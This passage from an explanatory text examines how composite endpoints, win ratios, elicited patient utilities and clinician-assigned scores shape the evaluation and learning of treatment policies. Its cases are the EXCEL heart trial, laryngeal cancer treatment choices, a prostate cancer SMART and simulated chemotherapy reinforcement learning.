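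The investigators could use the same analysis to defend their definition. A procedural heart attack as they defined it roughly doubled the risk of dying from heart disease after either treatment. One that met the universal definition multiplied the risk by about 12 after surgery (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 29) but made no clear difference after stents (1.14, interval 0.35 to 3.67). Counting a universal-definition heart attack equally after either treatment would therefore understate the harm to surgical patients. But the trial already counts deaths. If an enzyme rise is included only because it predicts death, it is a surrogate inside an endpoint that was supposed to consist of events that matter to patients, and a good predictor can mislead, as it did with the heart rhythm drugs.

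ACC's *Global CV Societies Release Updated Universal Definition of MI* (2026) announced a fifth version of the definition in August. HCPLive (2026) reports that it defines a procedure-related heart attack by a coronary complication within 30 days, with no enzyme threshold and the same criteria for stents and surgery. EXCEL's investigators had wanted common criteria, and their critics had wanted to end diagnosis by enzymes alone. A treatment policy trained on records labeled under an older definition would inherit its disputed criteria for procedure-related heart attacks.

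### The weights inside a composite

Nick Freemantle, a statistician who had reviewed the European guidelines for the surgeons, later called EXCEL a "beautiful textbook example" of a composite going wrong, according to Cardiovascular News' *EACTS speakers question evidence underpinning guidelines for left main revascularisation*. Writing the composite as a utility makes the difficulty easier to see. Let $D$, $S$ and $M$ equal 1 if a patient has died, had a stroke or had a heart attack by three years, and 0 otherwise. Counting first events gives each patient the score

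$$U=-\max(D,S,M).$$

Only a patient's first event subtracts a point. A patient whose enzymes rose after surgery and who then felt well for three years scores −1, as does a patient who died. If the first patient had died in the third year, the score would still be −1. In EXCEL's three-year data, 137 stent patients had at least one event, but the separate counts of 71 deaths, 20 patients with strokes and 72 with heart attacks add up to 163. The total is higher partly because fatal heart attacks and strokes appear twice, and partly because some patients suffered later harm that the composite did not count.

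Frequent events also have more influence on the combined endpoint than rare ones. Among patients who had a primary event, 57 of 135 (42%) in the surgery group and 36 of 137 (26%) in the stent group had a heart attack around the procedure.

Suppose instead that every event counts, with a stroke costing $s$ times as much as a death and a heart attack $m$ times as much. The groups were almost the same size, so the raw counts are enough for a rough comparison. Stents had 18 more deaths, 6 fewer strokes and 5 fewer heart attacks, which puts them behind by

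$$18-6s-5m.$$

With equal weights, stents are behind by 7 death-equivalents. If strokes and heart attacks count half as much as deaths, stents are behind by 12.5. The treatments are equal only if a patient considers a stroke or a heart attack about 1.6 times as bad as dying. The gap in deaths at three years could be due to chance (p = 0.11), so these figures don't prove that surgery is better, but they do show that the near-tie in the composite depended on ignoring later events. Under the universal definition of a heart attack, surgery does better on heart attacks too, so stents are ahead only on strokes.

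Patients and researchers weight these events differently. In *Rethinking Composite End Points in Clinical Trials*, Stolker and colleagues (2014) asked 785 heart patients and 164 clinical trial authors to divide 25 points among five events according to how bad they were. On average, patients gave a heart attack 1.12 times the weight of a death and a stroke 1.08 times. Trial authors gave them 0.63 and 0.53 times the weight of a death. In the calculation above, stents are behind by about 6 with the patients' weights and about 12 with the researchers'. For these three events, equal weighting is closer to the average patient's view than to the average researcher's. But a patient asked about a heart attack is unlikely to be picturing an enzyme result, and both groups gave a repeat procedure less than half the weight of a death. Dividing points is also a cruder way to measure a trade-off than the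 surveys in the laryngeal cancer case.

Many heart trials include repeat procedures in their composite endpoint. NOBLE, another trial of the same two treatments, included them but left out heart attacks around the time of the procedure, and its results favored surgery. In EXCEL, 12.6% of stent patients and 7.5% of surgical patients needed a repeat procedure within three years. Adding these to the composite widened the gap between the treatments from 0.7 to 4.0 percentage points.

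Milder events often account for most of a composite endpoint's apparent benefit. In *Problems with use of composite end points in cardiovascular trials* (2007), Ferreira-González and colleagues reviewed 114 heart trials and found that treatments reduced deaths by 8% and the components least important to patients by 33%. The milder components were also more common, which further increased their influence on the combined result. A reader who sees only that result could easily conclude that a treatment saves lives when it mainly prevents hospital visits.

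### Comparing patients in pairs

The win ratio is meant to reflect the order of importance of events without assigning them weights. It pairs every patient in one group with every patient in the other. The patient who lives longer wins the pair. If both are alive at the end of follow-up, the comparison moves to strokes, then to heart attacks, and a pair with no difference on any of these is a tie. The win ratio is one group's wins divided by its losses.

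In an invented example with three patients per treatment, one stent patient dies, one surgery patient has a heart attack, and the other four have no events. The composite event rate is one in three for both treatments. Pairing each stent patient with each surgery patient gives nine comparisons. The stent patient who died loses all three of their comparisons, because death ranks as worse than a heart attack. The other two stent patients each beat the surgery patient who had the heart attack and tie with the other two. Stents therefore have 2 wins, 3 losses and 4 ties, a win ratio of 2/3, which favors surgery.

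Desirability of outcome ranking, which researchers developed for antibiotic trials, starts from the patient's whole course. They sort possible courses from best to worst, and can place "heart attack with lasting breathlessness" below "heart attack with full recovery". Then they calculate the chance that a random patient on one treatment has a better course than a random patient on the other, counting a tie as half. For the same six patients, with death ranked last, the result for stents is

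$$\frac{2+\tfrac12\times 4}{9}=0.44,$$

where 0.5 would mean no difference. This measure moves toward 0.5 as ties become more common, while the win ratio ignores them and can look impressive when very few pairs differ.

Neither method would have ended the EXCEL dispute. At three years, 91.8% of stent patients and 94.1% of surgical patients were alive, so both patients would be alive in about 86% of pairs. Those pairs would then be compared on strokes and heart attacks, and the result would again depend on how heart attacks are defined. Ranking death first only sets the order of comparison, so a milder but more common event can still decide more pairs than death does.

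Comparing pairs can also go in circles. Suppose that three treatments each give one of three survival times, in years, with equal chances:

| Treatment | Possible survival | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4 or 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6 or 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5 or 7 | 5 |

A beats B in 5 of the 9 pairs of patients. A's 2-year result wins one pair, its 4-year result wins one, and its 9-year result wins all three. B also beats C in 5 of 9, and C beats A in 5 of 9, so each treatment loses to another and none is best. If researchers compare two treatments, drop the loser and test the winner against the third, the one tested last always wins, so the order of testing decides the recommendation. The method also leaves out the size of a win. If A's best result were 90 years instead of 9, C would still beat A.

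A trial with two groups can't produce a circle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But a SMART may contain eight policies, which can form one. A learning method needs a policy that is at least as good as all the others, and a circle may leave none.

### Policies for ranked outcomes

Duke, Laber and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal treatment strategies for prioritized outcomes*, rank the outcomes but compare policies by their averages, which rules out circles. Researchers put the outcomes in order and give each a threshold $\delta$, the largest difference that they regard as clinically unimportant. For a patient with starting history $h_1$, a policy $\pi$ is good enough on outcome $k$ if

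$$V_k^{*}(h_1)-V_k(h_1,\pi)\le\delta_k,$$

where $V_k$ is the average result under that policy and $V_k^{*}$ is the best that any policy can achieve. The method keeps the policies that are good enough on the top outcome, then those that are also good enough on the next, and continues down the list. If some policies pass on every outcome, it picks the one with the best average on the top outcome. If it reaches an outcome on which none of the remaining policies is good enough, it picks whichever of them does best on that outcome.

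To estimate the averages, Duke and colleagues work backwards through the stages as in Q-learning, but predict all outcomes together for each candidate policy. At the second stage, they search only rules that would be best for some weighted mixture of the outcomes. They learn the policy from half the patients and evaluate it on the other half.

They applied the method to a SMART of online HIV-prevention programs with 1,024 adolescent men who have sex with men. The outcomes, in order, were avoiding condomless sex with a casual partner, getting tested, and confidence about using condoms on a scale from 0 to 1. Each threshold was 0.05.

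| Policy | Avoided condomless casual sex | Tested | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked outcomes | 91% | 9% | 0.79 |
| Best for the first outcome alone | 91% | 4% | 0.73 |
| Best for testing alone | 78% | 13% | 0.73 |
| Best for confidence alone | 80% | 8% | 0.80 |
| Four fixed policies in the trial | 79–83% | 5–10% | 0.72–0.74 |

The ranked policy did no worse on the first outcome than the policy that considered only that outcome, and it did better on the other two. The method works best in cases like this, when several policies are nearly equal on the top outcome. The thresholds deserve more scrutiny, though, because five points is a small difference when the best policy reaches 91% but a large one for testing, where the best reaches 13%.

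When the outcomes conflict, the ranking rules out any loss on the top outcome larger than its threshold, however large the gain on the others. In one of the paper's simulations, a policy that maximized the plain average of three outcomes scored 0.79 on the first and 1.29 on the second, while the ranked policy scored 1.30 and 0.19. Because the threshold was only 0.1, the ranked policy lost 1.10 on the second outcome to gain 0.51 on the first.

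In the earlier two-drug example, suppose that months alive rank first and quality-adjusted months second, with a threshold of 0.5 for the second. If the threshold for survival is 3 months, only drug A followed by intensive treatment is good enough, and the patient gets it however unpleasant it is. If the threshold is 4 months, maintenance after drug A also qualifies, and the method selects it instead. The threshold therefore acts much like a preference weight. Asking for it may be easier than asking for a weight, as researchers did with doctors in the prostate cancer case, but a patient who would give up five months to feel better still needs a different threshold from one who would give up none. Duke and colleagues suggest extending the method to list every acceptable policy, so that the choice among them can be based on personal preference.

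## Laryngeal cancer: measuring how patients trade survival against speech

Since the 1970s, researchers have directly asked people how much of their own life they would give up to avoid a health problem. Stolker and colleagues did not ask heart patients this about stroke in their points survey. One of the best-known studies to ask such a question concerns cancer of the larynx, or voice box.

McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981), in *Speech and survival*, considered stage T3 tumors, which have immobilized the vocal cords but have not spread to neighboring structures. About 60% of patients were alive three years after laryngectomy, the surgical removal of the larynx, but they had lost normal speech. With radiation, only 30 to 40% were alive after three years, but their speech was normal or nearly so. The investigators interviewed 37 healthy volunteers (12 firefighters and 25 middle and upper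 managers), measured how each person valued length of life and keeping their voice, and worked out which treatment suited those values. Radiation suited the values of about 20% of the volunteers. That is seven or eight people, so the share among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to a third.

The calculation uses expected utility, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A simplified version counts only whether the patient is alive at three years. Let life with normal speech be worth 1, death 0, and life without normal speech $q$. With 35% survival after radiation, the two treatments score

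$$\text{surgery}=0.60\,q,\qquad \text{radiation}=0.35.$$

Radiation is better for anyone whose $q$ is below 0.58 (0.35/0.60). The cutoff falls to 0.50 if survival after radiation is 30% and rises to 0.67 if it is 40%. A policy rewarded for three-year survival would choose surgery for everyone. That would be right for most of the volunteers, but about one in five, whom survival data could not identify, would lose a voice that mattered more to them than the higher chance of survival.

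Doctors could soon also offer chemotherapy followed by radiation. Forastiere (2003) describes a US Department of Veterans Affairs trial that compared this treatment with surgery and radiation. Two-year survival was 68% in both groups, and 64% of the patients who started with chemotherapy kept their larynx. But a preserved larynx may work badly. *Chemoradiotherapy but Not Radiotherapy Alone for Larynx Preservation in T3* cites the average values that patients gave to life after each treatment. When the result was good, they rated life with a preserved larynx at 0.64 and life after laryngectomy at 0.56. When it was poor, the ratings were 0.33 and 0.32. A policy rewarded for preserving the larynx would therefore optimize a proxy, since patients value a good result without a larynx far more than a poor result with one.

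### Three ways to ask

In a standard gamble, an interviewer asks a person to choose between living in a given state of health, such as without natural speech, and accepting a treatment that will either give them perfect health or kill them. The interviewer asks how likely a cure would have to be before the person accepted the treatment. *Cognitive impairment and preferences for current health* describes a computer version that shows the risk of death as blacked-out faces in a grid of 100. The program raises and lowers the risk until the person cannot choose between the two options. If that happens at a 90% chance of cure, the value of living without natural speech is 0.90.

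A time trade-off replaces the risk of death with a shorter life. An interviewer might ask, "Would you rather live 20 years without natural speech, or 16 years in perfect health?" The interviewer then varies the shorter period until the two options seem equal. Someone who is indifferent at 16 years gives life without natural speech a value of 16/20, or 0.80.

A discrete choice experiment asks people to choose repeatedly between treatments that differ in several ways at once. One question might offer treatment A, with 24 months of life and severe nausea, or treatment B, with 18 months and no nausea. The usual analysis gives each option a value $V$ and assumes that the probability of choosing A is

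$$P(A)=\frac{e^{V_A}}{e^{V_A}+e^{V_B}}.$$

This is the logit formula. Researchers find the weights that best fit everyone's choices. Suppose that each month of life adds 0.05 and severe nausea subtracts 0.6. Then $V_A$ is 24 × 0.05 − 0.6 = 0.6 and $V_B$ is 18 × 0.05 = 0.9, so the model predicts that 43% of people will choose A. The two treatments would be equally popular if A offered 30 months. The exchange rate is 0.6 / 0.05 = 12, so a person with these weights would give up 12 months of life to avoid severe nausea. The chronic low back pain case shows how a learning method can use questionnaire answers to estimate a patient's weights.

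The gamble and the time trade-off put one number on a whole state of health, while a choice experiment values its parts separately. This can show that researchers have been asking about the wrong part. In *Treatment Priorities in Patients With a History of Laryngeal Cancer*, Upton, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) gave 151 people who had been through treatment 15 choices each, in a type of survey that market researchers call choice-based conjoint analysis. A feature's importance is the difference in value between its best and worst levels, divided by the sum of these differences across all features.

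| Feature | Worst level offered | Average importance |
|---|---|---|
| Swallowing | All nutrition through a feeding tube | 25.7% |
| Lifespan | 20 years shorter than expected | 21.5% |
| Chance of cure | 50% | 14.0% |
| Breathing | Significant limits on physical activity | 12.8% |
| Voice | Loss of natural voice, speech with rehabilitation | 9.2% |
| Type of treatment | No fixed order | 9.1% |
| Self-image | Feeling much worse about one's body | 7.7% |

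Voice, the only aspect of quality of life in the 1981 study, came fifth. In an earlier survey of healthy people by the same group, it had come second, after lifespan and ahead of swallowing. Upton and colleagues conclude that swallowing is the former patients' top priority, but this depends on how the survey divided up the outcomes. Lifespan and cure both concern survival, and have a combined share of 35.5%. The shares also depend on how bad the worst option for each outcome was. If the largest loss of lifespan had been 10 years, lifespan would probably have had a smaller share, and with a median age of 65, many participants may not have expected to live another 20 years anyway. Individuals also differed widely, with standard deviations of 8.4 points for swallowing and 9.3 for lifespan, each about twice the gap between the two averages.

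### Illness and adaptation

Within months, a letter by Wise, Fried and colleagues (1982), also titled *Speech and Survival*, objected that the 1981 study had a serious flaw because none of its volunteers had laryngeal cancer. They argued that the anxiety and depression that often come with such a disease affect how people decide.

Later research found that illness does change people's answers, often in favor of survival. Upton and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which people newly diagnosed with head and neck cancer were more willing than matched healthy people to accept harsh treatment in return for longer life. *Could Primary Chemoradiotherapy in T2 Glottic Cancers Yield Results Comparable to Primary Radiotherapy in T1* summarizes a review of 20 studies of patient preferences in these cancers, in which 75% of patients ranked being cured as their top priority.

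*Patient and General Population Preferences Regarding the Benefits and Harms of Treatment*, a discrete choice experiment on metastatic prostate cancer, found that each extra year of life had a preference weight of 1.20 among patients and 0.59 among men from the general population (p = 0.004 for the difference). The general-population weight is about 0.05 a month, as in the nausea example. At the patients' weight, avoiding the same nausea would be worth 6 months of life instead of 12. Some of the difference may be due to patients answering more consistently, which also makes logit weights larger. The patients spent a median of 43 minutes on the questionnaire, compared with 21 for the other men.

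However, seriously ill people do not always choose the treatment with the best long-term survival. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer, for whom surgery offered better five-year survival than radiation but carried an immediate risk of death. The patients strongly disliked that risk, and for several of them radiation was the better choice. Such a patient might prefer a certain 5 years to an even chance of 14 years or immediate death, although the gamble averages 7 years. A single weight per month of life cannot represent that preference, because it gives the next month the same value as a month ten years away.

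People may also judge a disability differently once they live with it. In *Quality of life after total laryngectomy*, a study of 95 Brazilian patients, 78.9% rated their quality of life as good to excellent, and 90.5% considered their health at least as good as before diagnosis. In *Multidimensional evaluation of voice outcomes following total laryngectomy*, the average score on a general health questionnaire was 0.712 before surgery (40 patients) and 0.830 a year later (23 patients), though the change was not statistically significant. Both results probably overstate how well patients do, because those who die or become very ill are less likely to be surveyed. Still, neither result suggests that life without a larynx is as bad as a healthy person might fear.

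It isn't obvious whose answers a policy should use. People who have adapted to losing their speech know what it is like, but their standards may have changed in the process. Newly diagnosed patients have to decide from a forecast, but they will live with the result. A sensible compromise is to tell new patients how others have fared and then use the new patients' answers.

### Framing and disagreement between methods

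*On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982) tested whether people choose differently when the same risk is described as "90 of every 100 patients survive the operation" or "10 of every 100 patients die." McNeil and colleagues asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. All three groups found surgery substantially more attractive when the figures gave the chance of living instead of the chance of dying. Surgery also became more attractive, including among the physicians, when the investigators named the treatments and when they gave life expectancy instead of the probability of surviving to various dates.

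Giving patients both survival and mortality figures withholds neither from them, but it does not settle which wording to trust. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both figures and people who saw only survival figures each chose surgery more often than those who saw only mortality figures.

*The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment (1982)* warned that different techniques can give inconsistent results for the same patient. In the worked questions above, life without natural speech scored 0.90 on the gamble and 0.80 on the time trade-off, and one person could easily give both answers. Fear of immediate death makes people reluctant to take the cure in the gamble, which raises the score. The time trade-off removes years from the end of life, which people may mind losing less, and this lowers the score.

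Even a single method can give inconsistent values. If each year in a state has the same value, a person who would give up 4 years out of 20 should give up 2 out of 10. *Time trade-off*, a review of the method, reports that values often change with the time frame, though studies differ on the direction. The assumption that each year has the same value looks weakest for very poor health. *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states* reports interviews with Australian adults, almost half of whom preferred some time in a bad state to immediate death but wanted that time to be shorter rather than longer. Their limits on time in a very poor state ranged from 3 months to 2 years. For these people, extra months add value up to a point and then subtract it, so a weight of 0.05 per month would have the wrong sign for a long survival in that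 state.

### Asking doctors instead

Experienced doctors may overestimate patients' willingness to trade survival for speech, so asking them what patients want may not resolve these difficulties. *Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life (1997)* put time trade-off questions to 46 patients who had undergone laryngectomy and to 13 health care providers. Of the patients, 20% would have accepted a shorter life to keep their voice or their earlier quality of life, while 46% of the providers thought that their patients would. The size of the gap is uncertain because 46% is only six providers and the patients were looking back on an operation that they had survived. But if doctors do overestimate this willingness, they could recommend preserving the larynx to patients who would rather have the best chance of living.

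Doctors' preferences are no better as a substitute. In the heart survey, trial authors put more relative weight on death than patients did. In research that Upton and colleagues cite, 57.6% of ear, nose and throat specialists would consider giving up some chance of cure to keep their own larynx. Doctors can favor length of life in one disease and quality of life in another, so no standard correction to their answers would yield their patients' preferences.

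### Measuring again, with a margin of error

Given these findings, a patient's answer on one day should not be treated as their permanent utility. The findings don't justify leaving preferences out, because a policy that only maximizes survival still sets a weight for speech, which is zero. The answers are also informative. *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick* reports that, in studies at five centers, people who placed more value on prolonging life traded away fewer years, as expected if the questions are valid. In the prostate cancer experiment, 97.1% of participants passed a test in which one option was clearly better.

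Preferences, like blood pressure, can change, so clinicians can measure them again at each stage of a treatment policy. Someone who wanted the longest possible life at diagnosis may feel differently after six months of chemotherapy, and the second decision can use the new answer. Repeating the questions helps less when the first decision is permanent. A laryngectomy can't be reversed if the patient has a change of mind, so it is best to repeat the questions, with different wording, before surgery.

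Researchers can also report a range and check whether the recommendation changes within it. In the simplified laryngeal calculation, a patient who scores 0.90 on the gamble and 0.80 on the time trade-off should have surgery either way, because both scores are well above the highest cutoff of 0.67. The two-drug example is more sensitive, because the choice of first drug depends on whether the quality weight is above 0.6975. A time trade-off over 20 years in one-year steps can give 0.65 or 0.70 but nothing in between, so a one-year change in the answer can change the first drug.

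The same check works for groups. The prostate cancer patients' weight of 1.20 per year had a 95% confidence interval of 0.81 to 1.59. If a side effect lowers a treatment's value by exactly 0.6 on the same scale, it cancels out between 4.5 and 8.9 months of extra life for the average patient. For that patient, a treatment that causes it is worth taking for an extra year but not for an extra 3 months, and at 7 months the answer is uncertain. For the men from the general population, the range is 9.7 to 16.4 months. These intervals cover chance variation in who took part and how they answered, but not the effects of framing, which need a separate test with different wording. They also don't measure how far an individual patient is from the average.

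### Regulators' guidance

Regulators' detailed advice on such studies is now final for medical devices but still in draft for drugs. On March 30, 2026, the FDA announced the final device guidance, *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle* (2026), which replaces guidance from 2016 and follows a draft from September 2024. Its recommendations are not binding, and companies do not have to submit preference studies. In a talk on the guidance, Gebben, an FDA health economist, explained that the 2016 version concentrated on weighing benefits against risks once clinical data were in. The new one covers a device's whole life, so a company could survey patients before a trial to find out which endpoints matter most to them. RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on patient preference information for devices* (2026) notes an added recommendation that people who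 complete a survey on their own should first go through a tutorial and a quiz to check that they understand the questions.

For drugs, the main document is *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies*, from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. The ICH endorsed the draft for consultation on November 19, 2025, and the FDA issued it as draft guidance in February 2026. The guideline was still in progress in June, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*. In *ICH E22*, the health economics society ISPOR expects the final version in 2027 and points out that regulators have acknowledged the role of preference evidence in few drug decisions so far.

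The draft addresses several of the problems in the laryngeal studies. It recommends that researchers normally recruit people who represent the patients who would take the drug, and justify any other choice. Recruiting firefighters and executives would have been hard to justify. Researchers should also design questions to limit framing effects, cover the range of outcomes expected in the trial, and avoid extrapolating beyond that range. If they exclude people whose answers fail a quality check, they should also show the results with those people included. The draft also suggests using patients' preferences to weight the parts of a combined endpoint, as EXCEL's investigators could have done. It treats studies of health care professionals' preferences as separate research that should not replace studies of patients.

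## Advanced prostate cancer: doctors score the outcomes in advance

When researchers have no answers from patients, they can ask an experienced doctor to score the possible results of treatment, then look for the policy with the best average score. *Evaluation of Viable Dynamic Treatment Regimes in a Sequentially Randomized Trial* (Wang, Rotnitzky and colleagues, 2012) did this for a chemotherapy trial in 150 men with advanced prostate cancer, using scores from Randall Millikan, the oncologist who led the trial.

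### The trial

The trial ran at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston from December 1998 to January 2006. Millikan designed it with the statistician Peter Thall. Thall (2014), in *SMART Design, Conduct, and Analysis in Oncology*, describes it as the first SMART in cancer medicine. Oncologists at the center called it "The Scramble". It randomized each man to one of four drug combinations:

- CVD: cyclophosphamide, vincristine and dexamethasone
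- KA/VE: ketoconazole and doxorubicin, alternating with vinblastine and estramustine
- TEC: paclitaxel, estramustine and carboplatin
- TEE: paclitaxel, estramustine and etoposide

Each course lasted eight weeks. The first course of a combination succeeded if the man's level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood protein that tracks the amount of cancer, fell by at least 40% and the disease did not advance. An advance meant new spots on a bone scan, a 25% increase in tumor size or worse symptoms. After a success, the man took the same combination again, and this time his PSA had to be at least 80% below its starting level. If his first combination failed, the investigators randomized him to one of the other three. Treatment ended after two successes in a row or two failures overall, so a man could have two to four courses. A policy is a first combination plus the one to use if it fails,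 so the four combinations make 12 policies.

### Policies that doctors could follow

Of the 150 men, 47 did not finish treatment according to these rules. Two analyses published in 2007, one by the trial's own team and one by the statisticians Bembom and van der Laan, treated all 47 as dropouts. Thall later asked Millikan why each man had stopped. Doctors had taken 35 of them off chemotherapy because of severe toxicity or progressive disease, meaning that the cancer had advanced too seriously for the plan to continue. Millikan had left the rule for stopping in such cases out of the protocol because it was standard practice and did not seem worth writing down.

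A policy that keeps giving chemotherapy to a man who can't tolerate it is not a real option for him. It also violates the positivity condition, because he has no chance of following it. Wang and colleagues therefore added a rule that after severe toxicity or progressive disease, the man leaves the study drugs and his doctor chooses what comes next, which can include palliative care. They called the new policies "viable", and only 12 men had departed from them.

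Bembom and van der Laan found the highest success rate for CVD followed by KA/VE, but their analysis excluded nine men on that policy who had developed severe toxicity or progressive disease. Wang and colleagues counted eight of the nine as failures, and the policy dropped to fourth.

### Scoring each course

The trial's original endpoint was two successes in a row, which did not account for toxicity. For the new analysis, Thall asked Millikan to score every possible combination of response and toxicity in a course, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

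| Toxicity | Favorable response | No favorable response, but no progression | Progressive disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| None severe | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Severe enough to end chemotherapy | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |

A seventh outcome, toxicity so severe that nobody could assess the response, also scored 0. A man's overall score was the average of the scores for his courses. One man might respond to his first course and progress during the second, for a score of (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55. Another might respond to the first and then have two courses with neither response nor progression, for a score of (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.67.

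As long as the disease does not progress, toxicity that ends chemotherapy subtracts 0.2 from the score and a favorable response adds 0.5. Over a single course, a combination that caused such toxicity in every man would therefore be worth giving only if it raised the chance of a response by more than 40 percentage points (0.2/0.5). For a man who thought the toxicity twice as bad as Millikan did, the threshold would be 80 points.

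Because the score is averaged over courses, a man who responds to his first course but has to stop because of toxicity scores 0.8, while a man who goes through four courses without severe toxicity and responds to the first and third scores only 0.75. The investigators had not recorded toxicity or tumor status after a man left the study drugs, so the score leaves out the rest of the 32 weeks that treatment could last. It also leaves out death, although only nine men died in that period, evenly spread across the four starting combinations.

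A favorable response was largely a fall in PSA, which patients cannot feel. In his table, Millikan weighed this surrogate against toxicity, so even a patient who shared Millikan's values would need to know what a response was likely to mean for his own symptoms or survival.

### Which policies ranked best

Wang and colleagues estimated the average score under each policy by reweighting the men who had followed it, as in off-policy evaluation. A man randomized once had a 1 in 4 chance of getting his treatment, so he counts about 4 times, while a man randomized twice had a 1 in 12 chance and counts about 12 times. Without the weights, the average would underrepresent men whose first combination failed, because only a third of them went on to any particular second one.

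The table shows six of the 12 policies. Wang and colleagues averaged survival on a logarithmic scale, and the table shows these averages converted back to months. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, widened to allow for comparing 12 policies at once.

| Policy | Average score | Survival in months |
|---|---|---|
| TEC, then CVD | 0.78 (0.66–0.89) | 22 (15–31) |
| TEC, then KA/VE | 0.73 (0.56–0.90) | 26 (15–45) |
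| TEE, then CVD | 0.69 (0.51–0.87) | 29 (13–64) |
| CVD, then TEC | 0.63 (0.49–0.78) | 29 (19–43) |
| KA/VE, then TEE | 0.63 (0.48–0.78) | 18 (11–28) |
| CVD, then TEE | 0.56 (0.41–0.71) | 19 (10–36) |

The three policies that started with TEC had the three highest scores. TEC followed by CVD scored highest but ranked sixth on survival. CVD followed by TEC tied for first on survival but tied for ninth on the score.

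Neither ranking is firm, because at most 87 men qualified for a second randomization, about seven per policy. The scores differed by more than chance would explain, but the intervals overlap so much that any of the 12 policies could be the best. Chance could explain all the differences in survival. Most of the men lived long after the study treatment and went on to other therapies, which may have hidden any effect on survival. Some policies may also control the disease better for a few months while others extend life, but the trial was too small to show this.

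In a comment published with the paper, Almirall, Lizotte and Murphy tested how much the ranking of policies depended on the choice of score. They mixed the original success-or-failure endpoint with Millikan's score, giving weight $\delta$ to Millikan's. TEC followed by KA/VE was best when $\delta$ was below about 0.28, and TEC followed by CVD was best above it. CVD followed by TEE was worst at every $\delta$. The change in the best policy matters little, since the two leading policies differ by only 0.02 on the original endpoint. But the test varied only $\delta$ and kept Millikan's penalty for toxicity fixed.

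### A number for death in a simulated trial

Reinforcement learning usually needs far more than 150 patients. Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning Design for Cancer Clinical Trials*, tried Q-learning on simulated ones. Each simulated patient has a tumor of size $M$ and a toxicity level $W$, and receives a chemotherapy dose $D$ between 0 and 1 every month for six months:

$$M_{t+1}=M_t+0.15\max(W_t,W_0)-1.2(D_t-0.5)$$

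$$W_{t+1}=W_t+0.10\max(M_t,M_0)+1.2(D_t-0.5)$$

A dose above 0.5 shrinks the tumor and raises toxicity by the same amount, and a dose below 0.5 does the reverse. A tumor that reaches zero does not come back. The risk of death depends on the sum of tumor size $M$ and toxicity $W$.

Suppose a patient starts with a tumor size of 1.5 and toxicity of 0.5. After a month on the full dose, tumor size is 0.975 and toxicity is 1.25. After a month on a dose of 0.1, tumor size is 2.055 and toxicity is 0.17. Both pairs add up to 2.225, so the risk of death in that month is the same. The choice of first dose immediately trades tumor size against side effects, and it affects survival only through what happens later.

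Q-learning needs all of this in one number. Zhao and colleagues gave 15 points for eliminating the tumor, 5 for a clear improvement in tumor size or toxicity, −5 for a clear worsening, and −60 for death. The last number sets how much risk the policy will take. Suppose that one dose would change nothing this month, while another would eliminate the tumor but kill the patient with probability $p$. Ignoring later months, the second dose is better if

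$$15(1-p)-60p>0,$$

which means a risk of death below 20%. If death scored −600, the limit would be 2.4%. The number therefore amounts to an answer to a standard gamble, given once on behalf of every patient.

Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, criticized the score of −60 as arbitrary. They counted four thresholds and eight scores in the reward, and noted that Zhao and colleagues had found that these numbers strongly influenced the results.

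Researchers still build rewards this way. *Double Q‐Learning for Intelligent Multi‐Drug Scheduling in Cancer Chemotherapy Optimisation*, published in August 2026, simulates three drugs and rewards tumor reduction, minus a weighted penalty for total toxicity above a clinical limit. Toxicity below the limit carries no penalty, so the policy is not rewarded for sparing patients side effects that doctors consider tolerable. A review from the same month, *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care*, describes reinforcement learning as less mature in oncology than other kinds of machine learning. Its use in patients still depends on reliable simulators, careful off-policy evaluation and clinical testing focused on safety.

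### Comparing treatment courses instead

Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the numerical reward with judgments that one course of treatment went better than another. Fürnkranz and colleagues, extending a 2011 paper by Cheng and others in the same group, applied it to the simulated cancer patients. They compared courses by three rules:

- If the patient survives one course and dies in the other, the course with survival is better.
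- If the patient dies in both, neither is better.
- If the patient survives both, a course is better only if it does at least as well on both peak toxicity and final tumor size, and strictly better on one of them. Otherwise the two are incomparable.

The investigators created 1,000 simulated patients and allowed four doses, from 0.1 to 1.0. For each pair of doses in a given state, the program simulated 10 pairs of courses. It recorded a preference only if one dose won significantly more often. From these preferences, it learned to rank the doses for any combination of tumor size and toxicity. It then used the improved policy to simulate new courses and repeated the process up to 10 times.

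They tested the learned policy on 200 new patients against four constant doses and a random one. Higher constant doses gave smaller tumors and more toxicity, as expected. No random mixture of the constant doses could beat the learned policy's balance between tumor size and toxicity. The learned policy also ranked best on death rates, by a statistically significant margin.

The method worked without assigning a number to death, but it still involved value judgments. As with the win ratio, each pair of treatment courses counts equally, no matter how much better one outcome is than the other. If dose A gives slightly less toxicity and a slightly smaller tumor in nine pairs, and in the tenth the patient dies on A but survives on B, the program ranks A above B, nine pairs to one. The rules also don't rank two surviving patients' outcomes when one has less toxicity and the other a smaller tumor,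 which is where patients' values matter most.

The program made all of these comparisons by applying the rules. Doctors or patients could make them instead, and many would find it easier to say which of two courses they prefer than to assign a number to death. Researchers have also derived comparisons from hospital notes, as a later case describes.

### One doctor's values

Fixed scores like Millikan's are much easier to inspect than a learned ranking, because anyone can read the seven numbers and object to one of them. Fixed scores also suit small trials, because each patient contributes a single outcome and the investigators don't have to estimate preferences from the same limited data.

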